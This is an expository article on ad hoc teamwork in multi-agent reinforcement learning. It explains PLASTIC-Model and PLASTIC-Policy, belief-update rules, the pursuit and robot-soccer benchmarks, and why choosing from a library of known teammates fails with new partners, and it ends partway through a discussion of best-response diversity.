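# Cooperating with new teammates: why choosing from a library of known partners fails, and what transfer learning adds

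## Cooperating with teammates one has never met

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of designing an agent that cooperates on a shared goal with teammates whose behaviour it neither agreed on nor knew in advance. An agent is anything that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them, whether a robot or a program, and the *ad hoc agent* is the only one the designer controls. For example, a team of four search-and-rescue robots might lose a member at a disaster site and have only a robot from a different manufacturer to replace it. The replacement can drive, sense and lift as well as the others, but it has no information about how they divide up the ground or which of them gives way in a narrow passage, and no common radio protocol through which to ask. If it guesses wrong, it may search rubble the others have already searched, or block their path. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in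 *Making Friends on the Fly* (2017), point to the response to the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami, where rescue robots came from a variety of sources.

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, formally defined the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates. It challenged the field to build an agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. One of its examples is pick-up soccer, where a good player can join strangers in a foreign country, quickly judge whether they are better or worse than she is, and take a central or supporting role accordingly. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests whether language models can cooperate in this way through ordinary conversation, traces the idea to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005.

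*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions that most of the field makes. The agent cannot assign roles or train with its teammates beforehand, though it may bring general knowledge from earlier teams. It cannot control its teammates, but it can influence them as far as their own rules of behaviour allow, as a player who runs into open space may draw a pass. All the teammates share a common goal. They may also have individual objectives, such as a forward's bonus for each goal scored, provided these do not conflict with the common one. Most experiments use the simplest version, a single reward for the whole team.

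In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the designer typically controls every agent, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026). In this problem, the designer controls only one agent, which must work with a range of possible partners. In most studies, those partners differ in little besides their style of play. A related term, *zero-shot coordination*, refers to the special case in which all agents receive identical rewards. Researchers also use "zero-shot" more loosely, for any agent that must perform with new teammates without first learning from them.

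### Why a fixed teammate is part of the environment

Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward. At each step the world is in some *state*, for instance the positions of all the robots. The agent chooses an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number, written R(s, a) for action a in state s), and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the *dynamics* of the environment. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. States, actions, dynamics and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, and solving one means finding the policy with the highest expected reward over the long run.

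An *action value* measures how good an action is once its later consequences count too. The action value of a in s under a given policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and follows that policy from then on. Later rewards count for less: with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 today. For the best possible policy, the action values Q* satisfy the Bellman equation:

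Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it can lead to, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that has these values only needs to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

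Nothing so far mentions teammates, though what happens next plainly depends on them. Suppose the agent takes action a while its teammates take the combined action b, and the physics of the task gives the next state with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). If the teammates choose b in state s with probability π(b | s), the agent can average over what they might do:

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

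The sum now runs over the teammates' possible actions. The result, P̃, has the same form as the dynamics of a single-agent world, with the teammates as part of the environment. Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, can therefore treat finding the best policy for a given team as an ordinary single-agent problem.

When the teammates change, P̃ changes with them, but the physics and the team's reward stay the same. Suppose the replacement robot can either push a heavy beam, which moves only if a teammate pushes too, or clear loose rubble alone. Moving the beam earns the team 10 points and clearing rubble earns 5. If the teammate pushes nine times in ten, pushing earns 9 points on average, so the robot should push. If the teammate pushes only two times in ten, pushing earns 2 points on average, so the robot should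 clear rubble. A robot that keeps its old policy with the second teammate averages 2 points instead of 5, even though its skills and task haven't changed.

The *best response* to a teammate is the policy that scores highest with that teammate. It need not resemble the teammate's own behavior. Barrett and colleagues rejected the idea that a newcomer should copy its teammates, because copying a poor team limits how much the newcomer can help. Best responses are also useful for evaluation, since a low team score may be due to either a bad ad hoc agent or a weak teammate. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark study from the University of Texas at Austin and Google, therefore divides each score by the estimated score of the best response to the same teammate.

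The argument requires the teammates' policies to be fixed. A fixed policy can still respond to the ad hoc agent. For example, a teammate may step aside whenever the agent approaches, as long as it always follows the same rule. If the teammate's move depends on the agent's previous action, the state has to include that action. A teammate that learns during play changes the dynamics while the agent is still working them out, so the single-agent picture no longer holds without changes. Barrett and colleagues, like Nigam and colleagues, assume that teammates do not learn.

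### The test tasks

Stone and colleagues proposed testing an ad hoc agent by substitution, much as with the replacement robot. The experimenter draws a task and a team of agents that can reach some minimum score together, replaces one random member with the ad hoc agent, and records the team's score. The minimum excludes teams too weak for any replacement to rescue. The experimenter then ranks ad hoc agents by their average scores over many draws. The ranking applies only to the pool the teammates were drawn from, and a different pool could reverse it.

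The simpler of the two main tasks is *pursuit*. Four predators chase a prey that moves at random on a grid, usually 20 by 20 squares, whose edges wrap around so that an agent leaving on the right reappears on the left. At each step, all agents simultaneously move one square up, down, left or right, or stay put. A random order of priority settles collisions, and every agent can see the others' positions. The predators try to occupy the four squares next to the prey in as few steps as possible. Even this simpler task has about 10¹³ states on a 20 by 20 grid.

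Teammates in pursuit can differ in ways that affect how the ad hoc agent should act. Barrett and colleagues wrote four kinds by hand. Their "greedy" predator heads for the nearest free square beside the prey and ignores its teammates. Their "teammate-aware" predator lets the predator farthest from the prey take the square closest to that predator, and assumes others will move out of its own path. An agent that waits for its teammates to take their places, as it could with teammate-aware predators, may find a greedy one already in the square it needed. Since people who study ad hoc teamwork might write partners that are too easy to cooperate with, Barrett and colleagues also used predators that computer science students had written for a class assignment that didn't mention ad hoc teams. They selected 12 from one class and 29 from another.

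*Half field offense* is the harder task. It comes from the simulation league of RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, and is played on half of the pitch. The attackers, one of them the ad hoc agent, try to score before the defenders take the ball, the ball leaves the half, or 500 steps (50 seconds) run out. The limited version has two attackers against two defenders and the full version four against five, counting the goalkeeper as a defender. Players receive noisy readings of everyone's position and must act every tenth of a second. Positions are continuous, so nobody can list all the states, and planning with a model of the game is much harder than in pursuit.

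The seven teammates are six of the top eight teams from the 2013 competition and agent2d, a published code base. Their developers built them over years of competition, without this experiment in mind. But many teams in the league start from agent2d, so the seven may have more in common than their separate authorship suggests. If so, knowledge about one of them would be unusually useful for playing with another.

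Newer studies mostly use two other games. One is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which cooks in a cramped kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and serve it for a shared reward. The other is *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints to decide what to play.

In both games, agents that learned together can do badly with strangers. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, describe Hanabi agents that had come to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would immediately understand. In their own Overcooked experiments, they trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. They trained others with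 a model of human play, built from recorded games and treated as part of the dynamics, as described above. The first group scored very well with partners like themselves. When paired with a second human model, built from separate recordings, they struggled to match an agent that merely imitated people, while the agents trained with the human model did clearly better. The pattern was the same but weaker in games with real people.

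Some researchers criticise Overcooked as a test of adaptation. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, favour the newer OvercookedV2, which hides part of the situation from the players and adds chance events, so an agent is less likely to succeed with a rehearsed routine.

### Known, unidentified and new teammates

Stone and colleagues compared a capable ad hoc agent to someone who has a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate, and a method for telling which class is present. Each way a teammate may behave is now called a *type*, and the agent keeps a *library* of what it has learned about the types it has met. How much the library helps depends on how the current teammate's behavior compares with the types in it.

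If the teammate is known and identified, the agent recognises its behaviour and knows the dynamics, so only the single-agent problem above remains, though that may be hard to compute. If the teammate is known but unidentified, the agent has to watch it to find the matching entry in the library. A *new* teammate's behaviour matches no entry, so watching for longer will not find the right one. Barrett and colleagues designed their algorithm, PLASTIC, for this case too, assuming that a new teammate behaves to some degree like past ones.

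A teammate is "new" in this sense if its behaviour is unfamiliar to the agent. A robot fresh from the factory is a known teammate if it runs software the agent has already worked with, and an old partner becomes a new teammate after an update that changes how it moves. The ad hoc agent cannot tell in advance whether a teammate is new. According to Mirsky and colleagues, methods that reason about types generally assume that every teammate will behave according to one of the types on file. Their survey names better performance with unseen teammates as one of the field's crucial open problems.

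Barrett and colleagues measured how well an agent's stored models predict its teammates' actions before play begins. Their index is 1 if the agent predicts the action probabilities exactly, 0 if it does no better than treating all actions as equally likely, and negative if it does worse. For the 29 student-written predators, models learned from the whole set scored 0.301. Leaving out the current teammate's own model lowered the score only slightly, to 0.280, while using only the hand-written types gave 0.098. Models of similar teammates were therefore much more useful than the hand-written types on this measure, even without the right model. This is only limited reassurance, because the index gives every state equal weight, although one wrong prediction beside the prey can do more harm than many in open space. The index also covers only predictions made before play starts, so it leaves out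 the advantage of having the right model in the library, which the agent can begin to identify during play.

### Transfer from past teammates

An agent rarely has time to set aside its library of known partners and learn about a new teammate from scratch. A few minutes of shared play are too little to build a good model of the teammate, let alone a good policy. This is the reason to look to *transfer learning*, which uses what was learned in one setting, the *source*, to do better or learn faster in another, the *target*. When Barrett and colleagues apply these terms to teamwork, past teammates are the source, current teammates are the target, and only performance with the target counts. Knowledge from the source can also make that performance worse. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) calls this outcome *negative transfer* and treats it as a long-standing problem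 in transfer learning.

Testing whether transfer has worked always means comparing the agent with one that did without it. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) lists the usual measures: the head start before any training on the target task, the difference in the best performance each agent eventually reaches, and the number of training steps saved in reaching a set level. A method may give a large head start but no lasting advantage, which would still be useful for a rescue robot with one afternoon on the site. An agent that cannot learn during play can benefit only from the head start.

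*JaxAHT* gives some indication that training with other partners can prepare an agent for a teammate better than training with that teammate. The study estimated best responses by training an agent against each test teammate alone. Agents trained on varied populations sometimes scored higher, even though they had never met that teammate. The study attributes this to transfer and generalisation, since a single teammate may be hard to learn from.

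## How an agent picks from a library of known teammates

Once play begins, an agent with a library has to work out which past teammate the current one resembles and act accordingly. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes such agents as having one component that infers the teammate's policy from a limited number of observations and another that estimates the best response to that policy. The paper's early example is PLASTIC-Policy, one of two versions of the PLASTIC algorithm (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation).

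*Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) introduced PLASTIC-Policy for robot soccer. Barrett and colleagues then described both it and an older method, PLASTIC-Model, as cases of one general procedure. Before play, the agent builds a library entry for each past teammate, and a designer may add others by hand. The agent gives each entry a starting probability, and in the experiments these were all equal. The probabilities sum to one and make up the agent's *belief*. During play, the agent chooses an action based on its belief, watches what its teammates do, updates the belief but not the entries, and repeats until the task ends.

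In PLASTIC-Model, each library entry is a *teammate model* that predicts what a teammate will do in each situation, and the agent uses those predictions to plan its own actions. In PLASTIC-Policy, each entry contains a *response policy* that the agent learned for playing with one team, and a record of past play that it uses to recognise that team.

### Revising the belief

Both versions revise the belief in the same way. The textbook method would be Bayes' rule. The agent would multiply each entry's probability by the probability that the entry gave to the action just observed, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. This works well if the library contains an exact description of the teammate, but models learned from observation are rarely exact. Suppose a rescue robot has a model of a past partner that always gave way in narrow passages, so the model gives pushing ahead a probability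 of zero. The current teammate is the same partner, but its sensors miss the rescue robot once and it pushes ahead. Bayes' rule then sets the model's probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it, while a poor model that gives every action some probability stays above zero.

Barrett and colleagues therefore use a gentler rule, the polynomial weights algorithm:

loss = 1 − P(action | model)

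new weight = old weight × (1 − η · loss)

The agent then divides each weight by the total, so that the weights again sum to one. The constant η (eta) is at most 0.5 and controls how fast the belief changes. In the soccer experiments it was 0.1, so a single observation could reduce a model's weight by at most a tenth before rescaling. The rule comes from regret minimisation, the study of how to do nearly as well as the best available predictor even if an adversary chooses the examples.

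Suppose two models start with equal weights, and η is 0.1. The true model gives each observed action a probability of 0.8, and its rival gives each 0.3. Their losses are 0.2 and 0.7, so each step multiplies their weights by 0.98 and 0.93. After 50 steps, the true model's weight is about 13.7 times its rival's, (0.98 / 0.93)⁵⁰, and the agent's belief in the true model is about 0.932. Bayes' rule would have reached 0.95 after three steps. But if the true model gave one of the 50 actions a probability of zero, and the rival still gave it 0.3, the agent's belief in the true model would end at about 0.926 under the gentler rule and at zero under Bayes' rule.

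The slower rule therefore makes sense for a library of imperfect models, though Barrett and colleagues mention only informal tests in its favour. It may not converge on the true model when a teammate acts partly at random, although they state that convergence is guaranteed if the library contains that model. This is because the rule favours the model with the lowest losses over time. If a teammate randomly goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, the true model's average loss is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a model that always predicts "left" has an average loss of only 0.40. With η at 0.1, the rule slowly comes to favour the always-left model, which Bayes' rule would have eliminated the first time the teammate went right.

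An agent can also avoid the zero by adding probabilities instead of multiplying them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, describe an agent called HBA (Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination), which they first presented in 2013. A user supplies HBA with a set of guessed types. Its basic form applies Bayes' rule. For each type, a second form adds up the probabilities that the type gave to the observed actions, counting recent actions more heavily, so a type whose probability has fallen can recover. The paper tests this on an 8 by 8 grid where two players collected food and the partner switched among four types every 10 to 20 steps. The weighted sum did significantly better than Bayes' rule, and as well as an agent that was always given the partner's current type.

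Sums also have a weakness, because an agent that uses them may never become certain of its teammate's type. In *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019, first appeared in 2014), Albrecht and Ramamoorthy consider a teammate that always chooses action A and a rival type that chooses A half the time. If all steps count equally, the true type's sum grows by 1 at each step and the rival's by 0.5, so the belief in the true type settles at two thirds, however long the agent watches. Bayes' rule and the polynomial weights rule would bring that belief to one because they multiply instead of adding.

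Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that an agent using Bayes' rule will eventually predict its teammate correctly if the teammate's type is fixed and the agent starts by giving every type in a complete library some probability. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will identify the type, because two types may behave alike in every situation that comes up.

### PLASTIC-Model: predicting teammates and planning around them

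To build its library for the pursuit task, the agent watched each past team for 50,000 steps and learned a separate decision tree for each. A decision tree predicts the next move from the answers to a series of questions, such as whether the predator is already next to the prey. The questions concern the positions of the prey and the other predators, which squares around the prey are occupied, and the teammate's last two moves, which roughly indicate where it is heading. Barrett and colleagues tried several other learning methods, but trees gave the best combination of accuracy and training time.

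The agent already knows the physics of the task, so with a model of its teammates it can plan its own moves as a single-agent problem. PLASTIC-Model does this with *Upper Confidence bounds for Trees* (UCT), a method that estimates the value of actions from simulated games. In principle, the agent could calculate the best action for every state exactly, but this took about 12 hours on a computing cluster for a 5 by 5 grid, and a 20 by 20 grid has about a million times as many states.

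Before each real move, the agent simulates many games from the current position. For each one it draws a teammate model from the library at random, with chances equal to its belief. It then plays the game out, choosing its own moves and letting the model supply its teammates' moves. The results feed a running estimate Q(s, a) of how well action a turns out in state s. During the simulations, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

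Q(s, a) + c · √(ln n(s) / n(s, a))

where n(s) is the number of visits to the state so far and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent tried the action there. The second term is large for actions the agent has hardly tried, so it looks at neglected options as well as promising ones. The constant c sets the balance between the two. When the simulations are over, the agent makes the move with the highest Q.

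The agent keeps the same teammate model throughout each simulated game. If it drew a new one at every step, the simulated teammate might set off left as one type and turn right as another, and end up somewhere that no model would have predicted. Barrett and colleagues pool the results from all the models, because estimating each action's value separately for each model would require many more simulations. An action's estimate is therefore roughly an average over the teammates the agent might have, weighted by how likely it believes each one is. HBA also weights the types by belief, but in its exact form it calculates the expected payoff over all of them instead of sampling.

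In the beam example, pushing averaged 9 points with a helpful partner and 2 with an unhelpful one, while clearing rubble averaged 5. If the agent thinks its partner is helpful with probability p, it expects 2 + 7p points from pushing. It should therefore push once p exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43, even though the partner is still more likely to be unhelpful at that threshold.

Barrett and colleagues first tested the planning alone by giving the agent the correct model of its hand-written teammates. They counted how many times the team caught the prey in 500 steps, with the prey moving to a random position after each capture. On the 5 by 5 grid with greedy teammates, UCT came close to the exact solution, with 91.68 captures compared to 92.82, and each run took less than ten seconds to compute. On the 20 by 20 grid, they compared planning with copying the teammates. With predators that head for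 the nearest free square but sometimes take a longer route, the team made 15.07 captures when the agent planned and 6.12 when it copied. With predators that pick a new destination near the prey at every step, it made 14.47 captures when the agent planned and 2.60 when it copied.

The agent then received all four hand-written models without being told which was correct. On the 20 by 20 grid, having to identify the teammates lowered the score significantly for only two of the four types, and the agent still did better than one that copied its teammates. The greedy and teammate-aware predators were easy to tell apart because neither moves at random, so one unexpected move is strong evidence against a model. The two types that act partly at random are harder to separate because they share many possible moves. The agent knew that all its teammates were of the same type, an advantage it might lack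 elsewhere.

### PLASTIC-Policy: choosing among learned policies

Planning by simulation is less practical in robot soccer, because the results of actions are uncertain and an agent using an imperfect simulator may favour moves that work only in the simulator. With PLASTIC-Policy, the agent instead plays many games with each past team beforehand, tries out different actions, and learns a response policy from the results.

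For each action it stores the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It then learns from these records by *fitted Q iteration*, which goes through them repeatedly and adjusts its estimates towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation with a recorded next state in place of the average over all possible ones. The agent doesn't need a separate model of its teammates' behaviour, because the recorded states already include the effects of that behaviour. To generalise to states it has never seen, the agent describes every state with a limited set of features, 20 in the full soccer game and 8 in the two-attacker version. The features include the agent's own position, the widest open angle to the goal and the distance to the nearest opponent.

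The agent also chooses among ready-made manoeuvres rather than individual kicks and turns. With the ball, it can shoot, dribble in one of two ways, or pass to a particular teammate. Without the ball, it has seven options, such as moving towards the goal or away from the nearest opponent. The agent gains 1,000 points for a goal, loses 1,000 for a failed attack, and loses one for every time step. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) keeps this overall design but replaces fitted Q iteration with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values.

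A response policy specifies how the agent should play with a team but doesn't predict what that team will do, so the agent uses its stored records to judge which past team its current teammates resemble. When the game goes from state s to state s′, the agent finds each past team's recorded state most similar to s and compares what happened next with s′. For example, if a teammate has just run towards the goal, a past team whose player did much the same in the most similar recorded state becomes more likely, and one whose player dropped back becomes less likely.

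Barrett and Stone turn this comparison into a probability by assuming that differences between the observed and recorded outcomes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4.0 for distances and 40° for angles. The agent multiplies the probabilities of the individual differences and uses the product as P(action | model) in the belief update. Barrett and colleagues point out that two states may be close by this measure but call for quite different behaviour. The gentle update limits the damage if such bad matches are few, but it doesn't help if they are frequent.

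The agent then plays the policy for the most likely team. Unlike the planner in PLASTIC-Model, it doesn't consider how much it would lose if it were wrong. In the beam example, an agent that gave the helpful partner a probability of 0.45 would clear rubble, although pushing would earn slightly more on average. But the agent can correct an early mistake without trying other policies, because it learns about its teammates from how they move, whichever policy it is playing.

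PLASTIC-Model needs one model for each kind of teammate and can combine them freely, while PLASTIC-Policy needs a policy for each team. With seven kinds of teammate and three places to fill, there are 84 possible teams, ignoring order, so PLASTIC-Policy would need 84 policies to cover them all, while PLASTIC-Model would need only seven models. The soccer experiments avoided this problem because all the teammates in a game came from the same team. PLASTIC-Model can also adapt more easily if its models change, because it only has to plan again, while PLASTIC-Policy has to relearn its policies.

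### The soccer experiments

Barrett and Stone trained the agent for 100,000 episodes with each of the seven soccer teams, where an episode is one attack on goal. They then ran 1,000 trials. In each trial, the agent joined one of the teams at random, without being told which, and played a series of episodes. They measured the share of episodes in which the agent's side scored.

They compared PLASTIC-Policy with four alternatives. An agent that knew which team it was playing with, and so always used the right response policy, set the upper benchmark, and one that chose a policy at random set the lower. A third agent used one policy for every team, trained on the combined data from all seven. A fourth used a *bandit* method, which selects policies by trial and error, mostly playing the one with the best record so far and occasionally trying another.

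In the two-attacker game, the combined policy scored in 38.2% of episodes. PLASTIC-Policy did significantly better than both the combined policy and the bandit throughout the 25 episodes that Barrett and colleagues plotted, and it soon matched the agent that knew the team. The bandit's scoring rate was only 37.7% after 100 episodes. It matched the combined policy after 1,750 episodes and reached 41.8% after about 10,000. Without the ad hoc agent, the team played one attacker short and scored in 19.0% of episodes.

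Results in the full game were similar, but the differences were smaller. The combined policy scored in 35.0% of episodes, and PLASTIC-Policy was significantly better from the third episode on. The bandit needed 12,000 episodes to overtake the combined policy and about 20,000 to reach 35.7%. Without the ad hoc agent, the team scored in 29.0% of episodes.

The bandit was slow because it learned only whether the team had scored in each episode. Distinguishing a policy that scores in 38% of episodes from one that scores in 42%, with a gap of two standard errors, takes roughly 1,200 episodes of each. Seven policies would therefore need about 8,400 episodes, the same order of magnitude as the 10,000 the bandit took. PLASTIC-Policy updates its belief about who its teammates are after every action, based on how they moved, which gives much more information about their identity than the final result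 does.

After five episodes, or about four minutes of play at most, the agent ranked the correct team as the most likely 90% of the time. In the two-attacker game, the probability it assigned to that team took more than 15 episodes to pass 0.9. This delay did little harm, because the agent only has to rank the correct team first to play the right policy. An agent that had to be nearly certain before acting, for instance because a wrong guess was dangerous, would have had to wait about three times as long.

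These results show that the agent can quickly identify a team it already knows, but not that it can cope with a new one. The current team always came from the seven for which the agent had stored policies, although Barrett and colleagues describe these teams as "previously unknown". The right response policy was therefore always in the library. The combined policy had the same advantage, since its training data included the current team. To test the agent on new teams, Barrett and colleagues could have removed the current team's policy and records before each trial, leaving the agent with the other six, as they did with the student-written predators in pursuit.

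Identification was also somewhat easier than in a real match because the agent received exact positions and velocities instead of the league's usual noisy readings. Barrett and Stone argue that extra noise would not change the problem qualitatively, since the players' own behaviour is already very noisy. They didn't test this, and errors in the readings would directly affect the comparison of observed and recorded positions.

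### Blending policies, and recognising teams from less information

An agent that plays one policy at a time does worse if it keeps switching between policies. *AATEAM* (Chen, Andrejczuk and colleagues, 2020) combines policies instead of choosing one. It trains one neural network for each past team, with an attention mechanism that learns which earlier moments in a game matter for the current decision. Each network outputs probabilities for the agent's next action and also predicts the current state. The agent gives more weight to the probabilities from networks that predict the state better, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total.

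Chen and colleagues compared AATEAM with PLASTIC-Policy in the two-attacker game, using five teams from the library and five from outside it. AATEAM generally scored more often, and the difference was significant for all but one team in each group. Chen and colleagues suggest that PLASTIC-Policy loses time by switching between policies, and that its search through old records may not finish within the tenth of a second allowed for each move.

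Blending may not fully explain AATEAM's advantage over PLASTIC-Policy. In the version of PLASTIC-Policy used for the comparison, the agent gathered evidence about its teammate only while it had the ball, so it had fewer chances to revise its belief than AATEAM had to revise its weights. The AATEAM networks also trained only on episodes that ended in a goal, which may have helped them improve on the policies they were imitating, even without blending.

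*RecBayes* (2025) states that PLASTIC, AATEAM and the later TEAMSTER all require the agent to observe the full state and its teammates' actions. The soccer agent in PLASTIC-Policy, however, inferred actions from changes in position. Other methods also require less information, with BOPA identifying teams from states alone and PO-GPL using actions and a partial view of the state.

*Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) removed both requirements with an algorithm called ATPO. The agent may not know the task either, so each library entry pairs a team with a task. For each entry, the agent estimates the hidden state as if that entry were correct, and checks how well the entry explains its latest partial observation. It then mixes the stored policies, weighting each by how strongly it believes the matching entry is correct. The computation grows in proportion to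 the number of entries. The agent still assumes that the library contains the current combination of team and task.

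## Why the choice fails when the teammate is not in the library

With a new teammate, an agent that picks from a library can lose points in two ways. Perhaps none of its policies suits the teammate, or perhaps one of them does and the agent plays another. Write V(π, C) for the average score of policy π with the new teammate C, V*(C) for the score of the best response to C, and π₁, π₂ and so on for the policies in the library. The agent's total loss is then

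V*(C) − V(chosen, C) = [V*(C) − max V(πᵢ, C)] + [max V(πᵢ, C) − V(chosen, C)]

where the maximum is over the library. The first bracket is the *coverage loss*, the score lost because even the best policy in the library falls short of the best response. The second is the *selection loss*, the further score lost because the agent did not choose that policy.

Suppose the best response to a new rescue robot would earn 9 points an hour, and the three policies in the library would earn 7, 4 and 2. The coverage loss is 2 points. If the agent plays the 4-point policy, it also has a selection loss of 3 points. It could recover those 3 points by choosing the 7-point policy, but it needs a new policy to recover the other 2.

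In the soccer experiments with PLASTIC-Policy, the library always contained a policy learned with the current team, so there was little or no coverage loss, and watching the team for longer reduced the selection loss. With a new teammate, the coverage loss may be larger, and watching for longer may not reduce the selection loss. Separating the two losses also assumes that the agent plays one library policy throughout. An agent that blends policies, or plans with several models at once, might outscore every individual policy in its library, which would make its selection loss negative.

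The agent cannot calculate either loss. To do so, it would have to play each library policy with the new teammate many times and also learn the best response, and if it had time for that, it would hardly need the library. It relies instead on its belief, which can mislead it about both losses.

### The best match may be a poor match

The agent's belief in a model measures only how well that model predicts the teammate compared with the others in the library. For a teammate with five possible moves, as in pursuit, model A might assign a probability of 0.30 to each move the teammate actually makes, and model B 0.20, which is no better than guessing. Under the polynomial weights rule with η at 0.1, each step multiplies A's weight by 0.93 and B's by 0.92, so A gains on B by about 1% a step. The agent's belief in A is about 0.75 after 100 steps and 0.996 after 500, even though A assigns 70% of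 the probability to moves the teammate doesn't make. Bayes' rule would reach the same level of belief in 14 steps.

This happens because the probabilities across the library always sum to one, even when no type in it matches the teammate. If the library has only one entry, the agent's belief in it is 1 from the start, whatever the teammate does. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, write that beliefs are "no measure of truth". A high probability for one type means that the agent has discarded the others, but every type, including the one it kept, may be wrong.

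Poor predictions do not prove that a model is wrong, either. If a teammate moves almost at random, even a perfect model will give most of its moves a probability of 0.30 or less. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a partner with three possible actions. Over five steps, the agent's model gives the partner's actual choices probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their product is 0.00048, less than an eighth of the 0.0041 that pure guessing would give. But the model never ruled out an action that the partner then took, and five steps are not many. Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test that an agent can run during play to decide when such a record is bad enough to reject the model.

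Bayes' rule does let the agent detect that the partner is not in the library in one special case. Suppose the library contains one type that always plays A and another that always plays B, and the partner chooses between A and B at random. Once the partner has played both, each type has a probability of zero and the belief is undefined, so the agent knows that neither type fits. The polynomial weights rule never reduces a weight to zero, so under that rule the belief shifts back and forth between the two types.

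A team can be new even when each member's behaviour is familiar on its own. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, two partners each play A half the time and B half the time, but never the same action at once. An agent that keeps a separate belief about each partner gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, though two of them never occur. This error matters if the agent's best move depends on whether its partners are doing the same thing. A joint belief over combinations can capture the pattern, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of partners. With ten types and three partners, there are 1,000.

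A missing type also affects how the agent gathers evidence. When HBA plans, it accounts for how its moves will change its belief, so it may make a move partly because the partner's reply will reveal the partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes the true type is in the library. If it isn't, the agent may give up points to distinguish between two types when its partner is neither.

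### Similar behaviour, different responses

An agent can fail even when its library contains a suitable policy, because the past teammate that behaves most like the current one may require a different response.

Suppose two robots walk 19 steps along a corridor to a fork. A casualty lies at the end of each branch, and lifting either one takes two robots. The robots turn at the same moment, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Past partner A kept to the left wall and then turned left, while past partner B kept to the right wall and turned right. The new teammate keeps to the left wall, like A, but then turns right, like B.

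Suppose each model gives a probability of 0.9 to the moves its own partner would make and 0.1 to the other partner's moves. With η at 0.1, each step along the left wall multiplies A's weight by 0.99 and B's by 0.91. When the robots reach the fork, the agent's belief in A is 0.83, so it plays its policy for A, turns left, and fails. The policy for B would have succeeded, so the coverage loss is zero and the selection loss is the entire score.

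Repeating the task makes the agent more confident in its mistake. Each trip provides 19 observations in favour of A and one in favour of B, and by the second fork the agent's belief in A has risen to 0.96. The rule counts every move equally, but only one move affects the score. The bandit method from the soccer experiments, which used only results, would do better. One policy always fails at the fork and the other always works, so a few trips would be enough to find the one that works.

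Conversely, teammates that behave differently but call for the same response fill a library with duplicates. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. In their example, two agents must reach the same landmark. A designer who wants variety might train the agent with teammates that take very different winding routes, all to landmark A. The agent then learns to go to A, and it fails when a new teammate heads for B. Training with two teammates, one with a single route to A and the other with a single route to B, would have prepared it better.

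Rahman and colleagues therefore measure variety by scores instead of behaviour. Let C(i, j) be the average score when teammate i plays with the best response to teammate j. The table of these scores is the *cross-play matrix*, and their measure, BRDiv (best-response diversity), is

BRDiv = Σ C(i, i) + Σ [C(i, i) − C(i, j)] + Σ [C(i, i) − C(j, i)]

The first sum is over the teammates, and the other two are over all pairs in which i and j differ. The first sum is large if each teammate does well with its own best response. The other two are large if a response meant for one teammate does badly with the rest. In the landmark task, where meeting earns one point, two teammates have a BRDiv of 2 if both go to A, whatever routes they take, and 6 if one goes to A and the other to B.

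The matrix also shows how much coverage a library would lose without one of its entries. If the agent had never met teammate i, its best remaining policy would score the highest other number in row i, so the coverage loss is C(i, i) minus that number, which is the smallest difference in the row. BRDiv adds up all the differences in the row instead, so a large set of teammates can score well on it and still contain a pair of duplicates.

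Rahman and colleagues trained teammates to maximise BRDiv and used them as a library for PLASTIC-Policy. They compared this library with others whose teammates were rewarded for following distinguishable trajectories, or were trained without any reward for variety. The agent then played with unseen teammates, some hand-written and some from other training runs. In one task, both agents had to stand in the same corner of a five-by-five grid, where two corners were worth 1 point and two were worth 0.75. Another was a foraging game with three objects that the agents could collect only together.

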